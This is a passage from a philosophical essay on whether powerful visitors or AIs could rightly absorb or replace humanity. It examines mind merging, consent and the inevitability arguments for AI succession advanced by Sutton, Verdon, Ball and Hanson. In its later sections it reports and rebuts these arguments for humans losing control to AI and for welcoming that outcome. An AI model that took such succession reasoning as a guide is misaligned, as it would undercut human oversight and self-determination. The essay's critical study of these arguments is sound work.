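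Valentini's position gives us less protection. If the visitors treated people more justly than a human tyranny did, replacing that tyranny would involve no procedural wrong. Humans in reasonably just countries could still object on the grounds she finds promising. But being cleverer or more powerful would not strengthen the visitors' claim to rule, because what matters on her view is justice towards individuals. Nor would her view permit them to absorb human minds, because a government cannot serve individuals if it ends their existence as individuals.

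Stilz's objection does not depend on the conquerors' faults, so it would apply here too. However well the visitors provided for us as takers, we might be unable to see their institutions as ours. She admits that this claim is weaker when a people is alienated but otherwise well treated, and may not justify imposing very heavy burdens on others. It could also fade if our descendants came to affirm the visitors' rule, as she thinks Hawaiians came to affirm American rule. But she counts such affirmation only when people can form and express their own political opinions, so approval that the visitors had implanted in our minds would not count.

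## What happens to those who are absorbed, and whether they can consent

The visitors in the opening case can benefit the people they absorb only if those people survive. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to continue to exist, and their main theories imply different answers about whether someone could survive mental absorption.

Suppose more advanced beings merge the mind of a woman named Mira with one a million times larger. The merged mind can recall everything she remembered, including the smell of her grandmother's kitchen. It knows that she wanted to finish a book on mosses and to see her brother make peace with their father, but it wants neither of these things, and nothing else she cared about influences what it does.

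### Whether Mira survives

On bodily accounts, a person is a living human organism and survives for as long as that organism does. If the visitors leave Mira's brain in her skull and link it to the others by radio, her body still eats and sleeps, so she is alive. If they scan her brain and destroy her body, she is dead, however accurate the scan. But survival in this sense may not be what matters to Mira, since a patient who has permanently lost consciousness can also be a living organism, and few of us would regard that as a future worth having.

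On psychological-continuity accounts, which go back to Locke, a person survives if enough of the later mind develops from the earlier one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defined this in terms of direct connections between a mind at two times, such as memories, intentions later carried out and lasting character traits. The mind is strongly connected across those times if it has at least half as many direct connections as an ordinary person has from one day to the next, and continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Mira keeps her memories but loses her intentions and character. Whether she survives on this definition depends on what share of the connections her memories make up, and nobody knows how to count the connections.

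Even if Mira qualifies as the survivor, the larger mind has a claim to be the survivor too. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine that Albert and Bob merge into "Albob". On some continuity theories, Albob is both men. But if Albert is the same person as Albob, and so is Bob, then Albert and Bob were the same person before the merger, which is false. Other theories avoid the contradiction by requiring that nobody else is continuous with Albob in the same way, and they may treat him as somebody new. A third option is to count whoever has the stronger claim as the survivor. Albert and Bob might tie, but the visitors outweigh Mira by a million to one, so they would survive with some extra memories and she would not.

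Parfit thought we should care less about identity and more about how much psychological connection remains, which is a matter of degree. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he imagined two people fusing. Someone who wants to visit Venice and someone who wants to visit Padua would become one person who wants to visit both. Conflicting traits would weaken or cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative would become a floating voter. Parfit thought only very self-satisfied people would regard this as death, since many of us would welcome some changes to our characters. He added that we could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as we choose a spouse.

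The comparison with marriage works only if the merging minds are of similar size. Suppose the merged mind's view on any question is the average of the original minds' views, weighted by size. When two equals fuse, each moves halfway towards the other's view. When Mira fuses with a mind a million times larger than hers, she moves about 99.9999% of the way. If she votes Labour and it votes Conservative, the merged mind votes Conservative. A follower of Parfit can say that her memories preserve a little of what matters, but much less than would be preserved for either voter in his example of fusion.

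### Speed, memory and a way back

The visitors could absorb people more slowly. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes replacing parts of the brain over time from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Sotala and Valpola also favour a gradual route for merging minds, through an artificial extension of the brain they call an "exocortex". It would take months or years to grow together with the brain, and could take over the brain's work as the biological part aged. They expect people not to notice the change, because people do not notice where in the brain their thinking happens.

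Suppose each day Mira keeps 99.9% of the original values she still had the day before. No day feels different from the last, and the chain of continuity never breaks. After 1,000 days she has about 37% of the values she started with, and after 5,000 days less than 1%. Someone who cares about direct connections between Mira now and the mind at the end should think the slow version ends as badly as the fast one. The slow version does give her some years of being partly herself. She can also stop partway if the visitors allow it, unless the wish to stop is among the first things she loses.

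Ordinary life also changes us slowly. A woman of eighty may share few aims with the girl she was at eight, and we rarely think the girl has died. But her later aims grew out of her own choices and disappointments, whereas Mira's new aims belonged to the larger mind before it met her.

It also matters what the visitors keep. The merged mind might remember Mira's childhood from the inside, as she does, or it might hold her memories as a library holds a diary. Sotala and Valpola foresee collections of memories that anyone could absorb, and suggest some people might seek immortality by spreading their own. If a thousand strangers absorbed Mira's memory of learning to swim, few of us would think there were a thousand Miras. Suppose instead that the merged mind forgets her past but finishes the book on mosses and looks after her brother, because it cares about them as she did. That seems closer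 to what she would want from survival.

The best protection would be a way to separate again. Cutting the 200 to 250 million fibres that join the two halves of a human brain seems to leave two conscious minds, and Sotala and Valpola think of merging as this operation in reverse. If someone later cut the new connections, there might again be two minds similar to the original ones. Absorption with a guaranteed return would be more like a long sleep than like death. But nobody in the merged mind would want what Mira wanted or have her reasons to separate. A separation that happens automatically after a month would therefore protect her much better than one that the merged mind has to request.

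### When absorption is killing

Philosophers who think death harms the person who dies usually say that it deprives her of the good life she would otherwise have had, even though being dead isn't unpleasant. On this account, the harm is the value of the life she would have had minus the value of the life she actually had. If Mira would have lived another forty years with one unit of well-being a year, and absorption ends her existence, she loses forty units. The bliss of the mind that absorbed her doesn't reduce her loss, just as a murderer's enjoyment of an inheritance doesn't reduce his victim's loss. If she survives absorption and enjoys 100 units a year, she is far better off.

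Partial survival is harder to assess. McMahan has proposed that we discount a future good according to how weak the psychological ties are between the person now and the one who will enjoy it. If Mira's ties to the merged mind have 1% of their usual strength, its 100 units a year are worth one unit a year to her, which is as good as her ordinary life. If the merged mind lasts for a million years, the discounted total strongly favours absorption, even though Mira would lose almost everything that made the future hers. We could avoid this result by holding that below some minimum of connection, a later mind's happiness does not benefit her at all. The minimum would be vague, but a vague boundary can still be real, as the one between being awake and being asleep is.

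Absorption counts as killing, then, if nobody exists afterwards whose good is also Mira's good and nobody can bring her back. Bodily accounts also require the organism to die. The other accounts do not, and in Mira's case it seems likely that too few ties remain for her to survive. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether a forced merger would be equivalent to murder. If it ends a person's existence, it seems to be, even if it is painless and others benefit, just as it is murder to poison someone painlessly and donate their organs.

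If philosophers have not settled whether people survive absorption, the visitors would be risking other people's lives by absorbing them. Taking that risk would be wrong even if everyone survived, just as demolishing a house without checking whether anyone is inside is wrong even if the house turns out to be empty.

### The case for joining

Danaher and Petersen (2020) think we might have good reasons to merge anyway. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* imagines a visit from a collective like the Borg, the enemy in *Star Trek* that assimilates whole civilisations, except that this one offers each of us a choice. A hivemind in the broad sense is a group whose members together form an additional agent that matters morally. Couples and companies already resemble this to some degree. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, have no moral value of their own and cannot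 be recovered. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two, because minds can share their reasoning and experience to varying degrees.

They begin by asking for an open mind. Many Europeans of the 1700s endorsed slavery, so we should expect some of our own moral convictions to be wrong, and our devotion to the individual may be one of them. They then argue that merging would allow a closeness that separate minds cannot reach and help us solve problems too big for one person. Some scientific papers already require so many kinds of expertise that no single author understands the whole. They add that merging would free us from the selfishness of believing ourselves separate and might give us a share in a very long life.

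Most of these reasons support partial merging better than dissolution. Two friends who could feel each other's grief would be closer than any friends today, but a single mind has nobody to be close to. Danaher and Petersen reply that people who seek intimacy want to remove the boundaries between them, and that this desire gives them no reason to stop at any particular point. Perhaps it doesn't, but satisfying a desire completely can defeat its purpose. A chess player wants to win more often, but she would probably give up the game if nobody could ever beat her.

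Danaher and Petersen's argument about selfishness draws on Parfit, who wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep fact of personal identity, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". He felt closer to other people and cared about them more, but he had only changed his mind about metaphysics and was still separate from them. A merged mind isn't generous just because it looks after all its parts, any more than a person is generous for looking after their own fingers, and it can still be ruthless to outsiders. The argument about long life has a similar gap. Danaher and Petersen observe that companies outlive their founders, but the founders still die.

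Danaher and Petersen have a better answer to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that a human being has to be a single agent because a person with conflicting motives and only one body must settle on one plan of action. They reply that this is a fact about current technology, and that several bodies might one day need a single plan too. If a hivemind were a larger individual, it could have the autonomy and responsibility that we value in people. Those values would then remain in the world even though Mira herself would not be preserved.

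Sotala and Valpola give more practical reasons for joining minds, few of which require anyone to stop being a separate person. An economist linked to a physicist might notice a connection that neither would have thought to look for. Minds that could read each other's intentions would find it easier to trust each other and harder to leave all the work to somebody else. Sotala and Valpola also expect some people to refuse, either to protect their friends' secrets or because they want to remain who they are. Some mergers would fail because the minds disagreed more than they had realized; two that joined to promote communism, for example, might discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

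### Counting happiness in a merged mind

People who argue from greater total welfare normally assume that each experience belongs to one subject. Merged minds might share experiences, as Krista and Tatiana Hogan may already do. They are conjoined twins with a bridge of tissue between their brains. When Krista eats ketchup, Tatiana seems to taste it, though only Krista likes it.

Suppose you and a friend share all the sensations of one hand, and somebody hits it with a hammer. Two people are now in severe pain, and it would be unfair to allocate painkillers as though there were only one. This suggests that we should count subjects. But some philosophers think every human body contains a huge number of overlapping subjects, since you would still be conscious without any particular cell. A large man would then contain more subjects than a small man, yet hitting his hand does not seem any worse,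 which suggests that we should count experiences instead.

We can explain both reactions by counting experiences, if we remember that how good or bad a sensation is depends largely on the rest of the mind that has it. The blow might terrify you and ruin your friend's hopes of becoming a pianist. You and your friend share the sensation but not the terror or the ruined hopes, so two people have suffered. If your minds overlapped almost completely, you would share nearly all of your experiences, and we would count the shared ones only once.

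On this view, total merger is a poor way to increase happiness. Suppose eight billion people have one unit of well-being each, and the visitors merge them into a single stream of experience worth 100 units. If we count subjects, and all eight billion still share the stream, the total rises from 8 billion to 800 billion. If we count experiences, it falls from 8 billion to 100. An enormous mind's experiences might be worth far more than 100 units, but the visitors would need to show that they are worth billions. A hive whose members kept most of their experiences to themselves would lose much less.

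A merged mind's happiness may not extend to its parts. If a mind's mood depends on how its parts fit together, a mind with a million small parts might be delighted while each part was miserable. The visitors could sincerely report that they are happy and still be wrong about how whatever remains of Mira feels.

### Agreeing beforehand

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should force people into a hivemind. Many people think nobody can validly agree to become a slave, and one objection is that agreeing to merge is similar. Danaher and Petersen answer that a slave keeps a sense of self but loses her freedom, whereas someone who dissolves into a collective no longer has a self to be unfree. They think merging is closer to euthanasia or suicide, though parts of the person live on in the hivemind. If a person can rationally agree to die for something she values more, she can rationally agree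 to merge. This seems right, but it counts heavily against the visitors' deadline, since killing people who have refused euthanasia is murder.

In the first year, the visitors' proposal might be a genuine offer, because Mira can turn it down and be no worse off. It becomes a threat once they announce that they will absorb everyone who refuses. If she signs in the ninth year, they gain no more right to her mind than a robber gains to a wallet his victim hands over. She may be wise to sign if volunteers get better terms, but signing shows only that she prefers one way of being absorbed to another.

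Dependence can pressure people to merge even without a threat, for example if the merged take over all skilled work and unmerged humans can no longer earn a living. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging if people who are willing to merge gain a large advantage in the labour market. They doubt that such laws would have much effect where the advantages are great and enforcement is hard. They add that the pressure might grow if minds run on computers, because successful minds can copy themselves, and those willing to lose their identities could soon outnumber the rest.

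Who caused the dependence partly determines whether it undermines consent. If newcomers divert a river and then offer water to any villager who joins them, they cannot use the villagers' agreement as a defense. If the river dried up by itself, the offer gives the villagers an option they did not have. Even then, newcomers with plenty of water would still be exploiting the villagers by requiring them to join in return for it.

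Pressure can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is possible without the person noticing. After nine years under the deadline, Mira might sincerely feel tired of being a separate person. The visitors could make staying separate possible again by withdrawing the deadline for good, then ask her a few years later to see whether her old preference has returned.

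The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty that remains even when nobody is under pressure. Paul asks you to imagine that you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you it is wonderful but no human can understand what it is like. You cannot imagine the life well enough to judge it, and you cannot simply rely on your present preferences, because becoming a vampire would change them. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, and that we can still choose rationally based on whether we want to discover what the new life will be like. Mira could merge for this reason only if she would survive the merger to make the discovery.

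Danaher and Petersen suggest that people try moderate degrees of merging before they do anything irreversible. This is sensible, but a careless trial could be worse than none. If each step makes Mira a little more eager for the next, she might agree to every step and end up merged to a degree she would have refused at the start. In a fair trial, she would separate completely after each step and spend time among unmerged people before anyone asked her to continue.

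Even free and informed consent might not stay binding forever. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, argues that your day self and your night self can be continuous in body, mind and life story and still be different units of moral concern. They can have conflicts that call for justice, as when the night self stays up drinking and the day self has to get up for work. If he is right, Mira at forty has limited authority over Mira at fifty, and a contract signed at forty to merge at fifty should probably let her change her mind.

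### Approving afterwards

The visitors may expect the people who refuse them now to thank them later. We sometimes accept this reasoning, as when parents take a screaming child to the dentist partly because they are confident that the child will be glad of it as an adult. Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), argued that interfering with someone for her own good can be justified if she consents afterwards, or if she would consent once she knew the facts. If you pull a woman back from a broken bridge, for example, she will approve as soon as she sees the gap. Carter recognised that any such theory has to exclude approval that the interference has manufactured.

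Retrospective endorsement is a weak form of permission. If a thief takes your car on the night of a storm, you may be glad years later that you could not drive, but he still stole the car. Retrospective endorsement can be good evidence that a change was beneficial, but how good depends on how likely the person would have been to endorse the change if it had been harmful.

Suppose we are 30% confident that some change to people's minds is good for them, and then one of them tells us she approves of it. The table shows how confident we should be afterwards, under three assumptions about where her approval comes from.

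| Source of the approval | Chance of approval if the change is good | Chance of approval if the change is bad | Our confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges with her own values | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| The absorber strongly influences her judgement | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| The absorber writes her preferences | 100% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the visitors have written people's preferences, so those people would approve whether or not the change was good, and their approval is not evidence either way. They may be better off, but we would need other evidence to know, such as the judgement of someone who had been merged and then fully restored. If absorbed people complained even though the visitors could have prevented it, we should take the complaints very seriously.

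The visitors' honesty would not help either. After her absorption, Mira would sincerely say that she was glad. Eight billion such endorsements would be no better evidence than one, because they would all come from the same source.

This argument might seem to prove too much, because education changes people's values too. A boy who hates practising the violin may grow into a man who loves music and thanks his teachers, but they helped create the values by which he now judges them. If his gratitude is worthless as evidence, people's own reports can hardly ever show that their education did them good.

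But teachers cannot guarantee that their pupils will be grateful. Many people grow up to resent their schooling, including many survivors of forced schooling, so the approval of those who don't is some evidence in its favour. Good teachers also help pupils criticise what they have learned, for instance by showing them how other people live. And a child has to get values from somewhere, whereas Mira already has her own.

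These differences are matters of degree. A school that cuts its pupils off from outsiders and punishes doubt can expect nearly all of them to approve of it, so we should discount their approval. The visitors could make Mira's approval worth having if they left her values alone, showed her whatever they liked and then asked what she thought. But that would be teaching, which they could do without absorbing anyone.

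### "Three Worlds Collide"

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a gentle alien species wants to improve humanity whether or not humans agree. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters are weaker than humans and eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Superhappies, the gentle species, are far stronger than both humans and Babyeaters. They have abolished suffering among themselves, but they feel what others feel, so human pain hurts them. They propose to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic misery from human life.

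Akon, who commands the ship, objects that humans have chosen to live this way. The Superhappies' representative answers that human children have not, and that a child with a broken finger only wants the pain to stop, not to contemplate its meaning. This is a good reply, and the humans can't consistently dismiss it, because they reason about the Babyeaters in much the same way. They respect the adults' wishes but cannot accept what happens to the children. Anyone who would rescue those children already believes that a culture's sincere refusal does not always settle the matter.

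Still, a doctor can treat the pain of a child's broken finger without redesigning the species. Most human children grow up to have lives they value, whereas the Babyeaters' children will die unless somebody intervenes. Akon's crew can think of ways to save them, but they do not know what to do when the children grow up and want to eat their own.

The Superhappies offer better terms than most conquerors. They would change too, by learning to make art and jokes, and all three species would adopt a version of the Babyeaters' custom in which the babies never become conscious. But the Superhappies set these terms and have the power to enforce them. They also say that if they met a species they could not repair, they would alter their own empathy so that its pain no longer hurt them. They could do the same with human pain, so their own distress gives them little reason to change us. They have to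 argue instead that the change would be good for us.

The story also gives a reason to distrust retrospective endorsement. Its humans have legalised rape and cannot understand why their ancestors objected. One man on board is old enough to remember when his generation nearly overthrew the government over the change, but he now only advises because he believes the world belongs to the young. The younger people's contentment is no evidence that the law improved anything. Humans would also be content after the Superhappies' treatment, and that would not be evidence of improvement either.

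Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, some of the crew destroy the star of a human colony to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, and fifteen billion people die. Whether this could be justified depends largely on what the change would do to people. Altered humans would keep their bodies, memories and separate minds, so they would lose much less than Mira does. If they survive the change, the main objection to the Superhappies is that humans refused it, and it is hard to believe that preventing even a serious violation of their wishes could justify fifteen billion deaths. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan commentary, sides with the Superhappies. It points out that people usually fear a life of pure pleasure because they imagine it without friendship or discovery, both of which the Superhappies have.

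### Altman's "merge"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He thought that humans had already begun to merge with machines through their phones, and that the merge could later take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. He thought a merge was probably our best hope, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

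Most of this is light merging of the kind that Sotala and Valpola describe. Someone with an electrode in her brain can keep her own values and, at least in principle, have the electrode removed. But Altman recommends merging largely because he thinks staying separate would be dangerous, and people who merge for that reason may be acting under the sort of dependence that weakens consent. Their choice would be free only if people who declined still had enough to live on and some say over what happened to them. The partners might also grow at different speeds. A woman could agree to join a machine roughly her equal, and if it later became a million times larger while she stayed the same, she would end up in Mira's position without having agreed to it.

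## The appeal to inevitability

Altman's advice to merge rests partly on a prediction. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes his 2017 guess that humans would either merge successfully or serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.) Other people think that more advanced minds will take over no matter what we do, and some of them conclude that we should let it happen or help it along.

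People who say that more advanced beings will inevitably displace humans may mean any of three things. Evolution, or the universe as a whole, might tend towards higher intelligence. Competition between companies or states might force the outcome even if hardly anyone wanted it. Or it might be pointless for any one person to hold back, because someone else would do the work instead. If physics guarantees the outcome, nobody can prevent it, but if competition forces it, the competitors could prevent it with a binding agreement. If an engineer's refusal is pointless only because a colleague would replace her, the two of them could still refuse together.

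### A direction in the universe

The British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism as a machine intelligence assembling itself, wrote in his essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The physicist Guillaume Verdon defends a more cheerful version through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement he founded in 2022. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), e/acc promotes fast, unconstrained technological development and trusts free markets to guide it. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon has also written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

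Verdon claims support from physics. In notes published under the name Beff Jezos, he wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. He bases this on a theorem that compares how likely a process is with how likely its reverse is. The more energy a process gives off as heat, the less likely it is to run backwards, which is why a dropped egg never reassembles itself. The physicist Jeremy England has used related results to argue that matter with a steady supply of energy may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it.

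None of this physics involves intelligence. A forest fire turns decades of stored sunlight into heat in an afternoon, so by Verdon's measure the fire does better than the forest. Entropy will also keep increasing in every possible future, whether AIs, humans or bacteria inherit the Earth, so we cannot use the law that it increases to predict which future we will get.

Evolution is no better as a guide. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself in a particular environment, and sometimes that is a smaller brain. A young sea squirt swims with a simple brain, most of which it digests after attaching itself to a rock. Bacteria have lived without brains for more than three billion years and still vastly outnumber us. Verdon could reply that intelligent things tend to prevail once they exist, even if evolution does not tend towards intelligence. Richard Sutton has made a more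 careful version of this claim about who wins competitions.

### Sutton's four premises

Sutton, a computer scientist, won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI succession". *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), which condemns the talk, quotes him as saying of succession that "we should not resist it". He restated his argument in 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

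1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion.

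Each premise is plausible, but all four are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. If we are 90% confident of each premise given the ones before it, we should be about 66% confident of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That probability would be alarming, but it is well short of inevitability.

Sutton is right that humanity has no unified government, but states can still reach specific agreements. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because most other countries signed a treaty promising not to acquire them. AI might be much harder to control, since nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track. But the lack of a world government did not make it impossible to control nuclear weapons, so the claim that AI cannot be controlled needs evidence about AI itself.

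The fourth premise conflates intelligence with power. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were probably cleverer than the politicians who decided what to do with them, but the politicians stayed in charge. Sutton can answer that a much larger gap in intelligence would matter more, as it does between humans and chimpanzees. Even so, beings can gain power over others without destroying them. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a 2023 discussion in which Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This seems wrong if animals count, because people hunted New Zealand's giant moa to extinction within about two centuries of arriving.

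Sutton's conclusion is also broad. It would be true even if our grandchildren had electrodes in their brains and ran the world much as we do, because "augmented humans" would have succeeded us. He accepts that some successions would be much worse than others, and he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". So he would have to object to the ten-year deadline in the opening case. He would also have to explain how an outcome can be inevitable if it should happen only to people who agree to it.

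### What competition can force

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks that many people in his industry privately expect humans to lose control of the world to AI. He said so in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, which he published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views were his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would give the AI systems control, and their rivals would have to do the same. Humans, he says, would "be driven by the logic of market competition to forfeit their primacy". This could happen without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting it. Each decision to delegate "can make sense on its own terms", he writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

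This is the most convincing of the three claims, because competition has often produced results that the competitors dislike. Suppose two firms are each worth 10 to their owners if both keep humans in charge. If only one hands control to AI, it is worth 15 and its rival 2. If both do, each is worth 6, because the owners have lost control of their businesses. Each firm gains by handing over control whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

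But both owners would gain from a rule that stopped them. In the early nineteenth century, a British mill owner who refused to employ small children had higher costs than his competitors. An 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and sent inspectors to enforce the ban. After that, a humane owner no longer had to compete with mills that used six-year-olds. Competition had made child labour look economically necessary only while no law applied to everyone.

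An international rule would be harder to enforce, and Ball does not claim to have one ready. He says the silent consensus formed because it is difficult to describe how humans could stay in charge alongside vastly superhuman machines. That difficulty is a good reason to worry, but it is weak evidence that no solution exists, since few people in 1800 could have described how a modern state inspects factories.

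### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Suppose 100 laboratories are racing to build a superintelligence, and each would stop if it expected at least 80 of the others to stop. They will all continue if they expect each other to continue, and all stop if they expect each other to stop, so either expectation would prove correct. If they continued, an observer would find overwhelming evidence that the race was unstoppable, but all of it would come from people acting on that belief.

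Something like this may be happening. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who does not want humanity to lose power permanently but expects that to happen once we have superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". Teslo has also said that some of the people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. If enough of them feel this way, they are partly mistaken about why they cannot stop.

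Some people also profit from the belief. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that presenting AI as unstoppable turns its adoption into a race, in which questions about cost and accountability sound like resistance to progress. A customer who thinks that everybody will soon have a product may buy it without first asking what it costs.

A population can lose control of its future without anyone taking it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. It counts giving up after a first failure as one way to lose control. On this definition, people who believe their future is already settled have lost some control as soon as they stop setting goals for it, even if the machines are still weak.

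### The peoples who were supposed to vanish

Many nineteenth-century settlers in Australia, New Zealand and North America believed that indigenous peoples would inevitably die out on contact with "civilisation", and that this was a law of nature for which nobody was to blame. In 1830, six months after signing the Indian Removal Act, President Andrew Jackson told Congress that it was melancholy to follow "to the tomb the last of his race", but that true philanthropy accepted this as it accepts "the extinction of one generation to make room for another". Eight years later, soldiers drove some 16,000 Cherokee people west from their homes, and by common estimates about a quarter of them died.

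Andrew Jackson compared the disappearance of Native American tribes to one generation making room for the next. But an old generation usually makes room for its own children, and soldiers don't force it to leave. Jackson also described the tribes' disappearance as fate while he was helping to cause it.

Charles Darwin made a similar prediction without offering it as an excuse. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that the "civilised races" would "almost certainly exterminate, and replace" the "savage races" within a few centuries. He hated slavery and was not recommending extermination. Someone who believed his forecast might have campaigned to protect the people at risk, but settlers more often decided that they could do nothing except be kind. The New Zealand politician Isaac Featherston reportedly said that the colonists' duty to the Māori was to "smooth down their dying pillow".

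The doctrine had real evidence behind it. Indigenous populations had collapsed in many places, mostly because of diseases to which they had no immunity. Governments of the time could have prevented some of those deaths, though not all. In 1832 the United States Congress paid for doctors to vaccinate Native Americans against smallpox, but the programme never reached the Mandan people of the upper Missouri, and an epidemic in 1837 killed most of them. An official who is sure that a people is vanishing has little reason to send it doctors or leave it enough land. In *Dark Vanishings* (2003), the literary historian Patrick Brantlinger argues that the prophecy was partly self-fulfilling.

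The prediction still turned out to be false. There were about 42,000 Māori in 1896 and there are nearly 900,000 now. The United States census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900 and 9.7 million in 2020, although part of that rise comes from more people reporting Native ancestry. Predictions about AI concern different causes and might be more accurate. But Featherston was as confident as anyone is about superintelligence today, and he had an actual population decline as evidence.

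### From "will" to "ought"

Even if the prediction is true, it doesn't follow that we should welcome the outcome. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. The abstract of Sutton's 2026 talk *The future of AI* does this in a single sentence, describing AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

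Hume's point is compatible with embracing succession, but it shows that the argument from inevitability needs another premise, presumably that we should embrace whatever is inevitable. Hardly anyone believes that premise. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would certainly hit Lisbon, we would not think people should be proud of it or try to speed it up. Sutton does give other reasons to welcome AI. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and he describes designed minds as a new stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Those reasons may be good, but they don't depend on succession being inevitable.

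The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked the idea that evolution could supply the missing premise. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" he said that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Natural selection explains how we came to have both kindness and cruelty, so it gives us no reason to prefer either. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" was misleading, because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

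Huxley thought ethical progress meant fighting this process, as a gardener fights weeds. But he compared the garden to an English colony in Tasmania, where settlers clear the native plants and animals, and he treated the native people as part of the wilderness that might overrun the colony. He recognized that success in the struggle for existence does not make anyone right, but he did not ask whether the settlers had a right to make their garden there, and the visitors could describe their own expansion as gardening too.

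Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general argument against Herbert Spencer, who tended to treat "more evolved" conduct as better conduct. If "good" meant "more evolved", Moore argued, asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But it is a sensible question, so the two terms differ in meaning. Many philosophers now think Moore claimed too much for this test. People could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, and it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though the words differ in meaning. Someone who thinks that property is intelligence, or the capture of free energy, would then need evidence, as chemists did for water, and the fact that something will spread is not evidence that it is good.

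In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks says that several leading technologists still confuse evolution with progress. He accepts that selection may favour AIs, but thinks it would probably favour selfish ones, which he sees as a reason to interfere with selection.

The economist Robin Hanson tries to connect evolution to what we already care about. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AIs are literally our descendants, although they have no DNA. He says that in the general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes that also tend to cause more like themselves. Human evolution has long been mostly cultural, he argues, and AIs are inheriting nearly all of our culture. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson concludes that we should see future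 AIs as children to indulge, not as competitors.

Even if we accept Hanson's definition, he has shown only that AIs belong to a very broad category. He admits that a computer virus is a descendant of its programmer, and that a pebble is a descendant of another pebble that set it rolling. A reader of his blog objects that he never explains why we should care about such descendants. Parents love their children for many reasons, such as having raised them, and it would be strange to transfer that love to something because a biologist could also call it a descendant.

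Hanson says the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those who, among other things, inherit more of our features, need our support and do the least harm to our other descendants. AIs that displaced our human children would be poor candidates by that last standard. The argument also does not support indulging the visitors, since they are not descended from anyone here.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper used the name "moral futurism" for the view that coming might is right. He had in mind the Marxist argument that we should adopt the morality of the class that is going to win. Popper replied that knowing who will win does not tell us whom to support, since we can foresee that a tyranny will triumph and still decide to oppose it.

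Moral futurism also makes right and wrong depend on changing expectations about the future. A French official who expected a German victory in the summer of 1940 would have had a duty to collaborate, then a duty to resist if he changed his mind after the German defeat at Stalingrad. By then the occupiers were deporting Jews from France, but on this view his duty would have changed because of the battle, not the deportations. His collaboration would also have made a German victory slightly more likely, so he would have been helping to bring about the outcome that was supposed to justify it.

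### What inevitability does change

Those who believe in inevitability are right that nobody is obliged to prevent what nobody can prevent. If it became clear that humans would lose their place in the world, people who had spent their lives trying to stop it would no longer have to, and money spent on prevention would do more good elsewhere.

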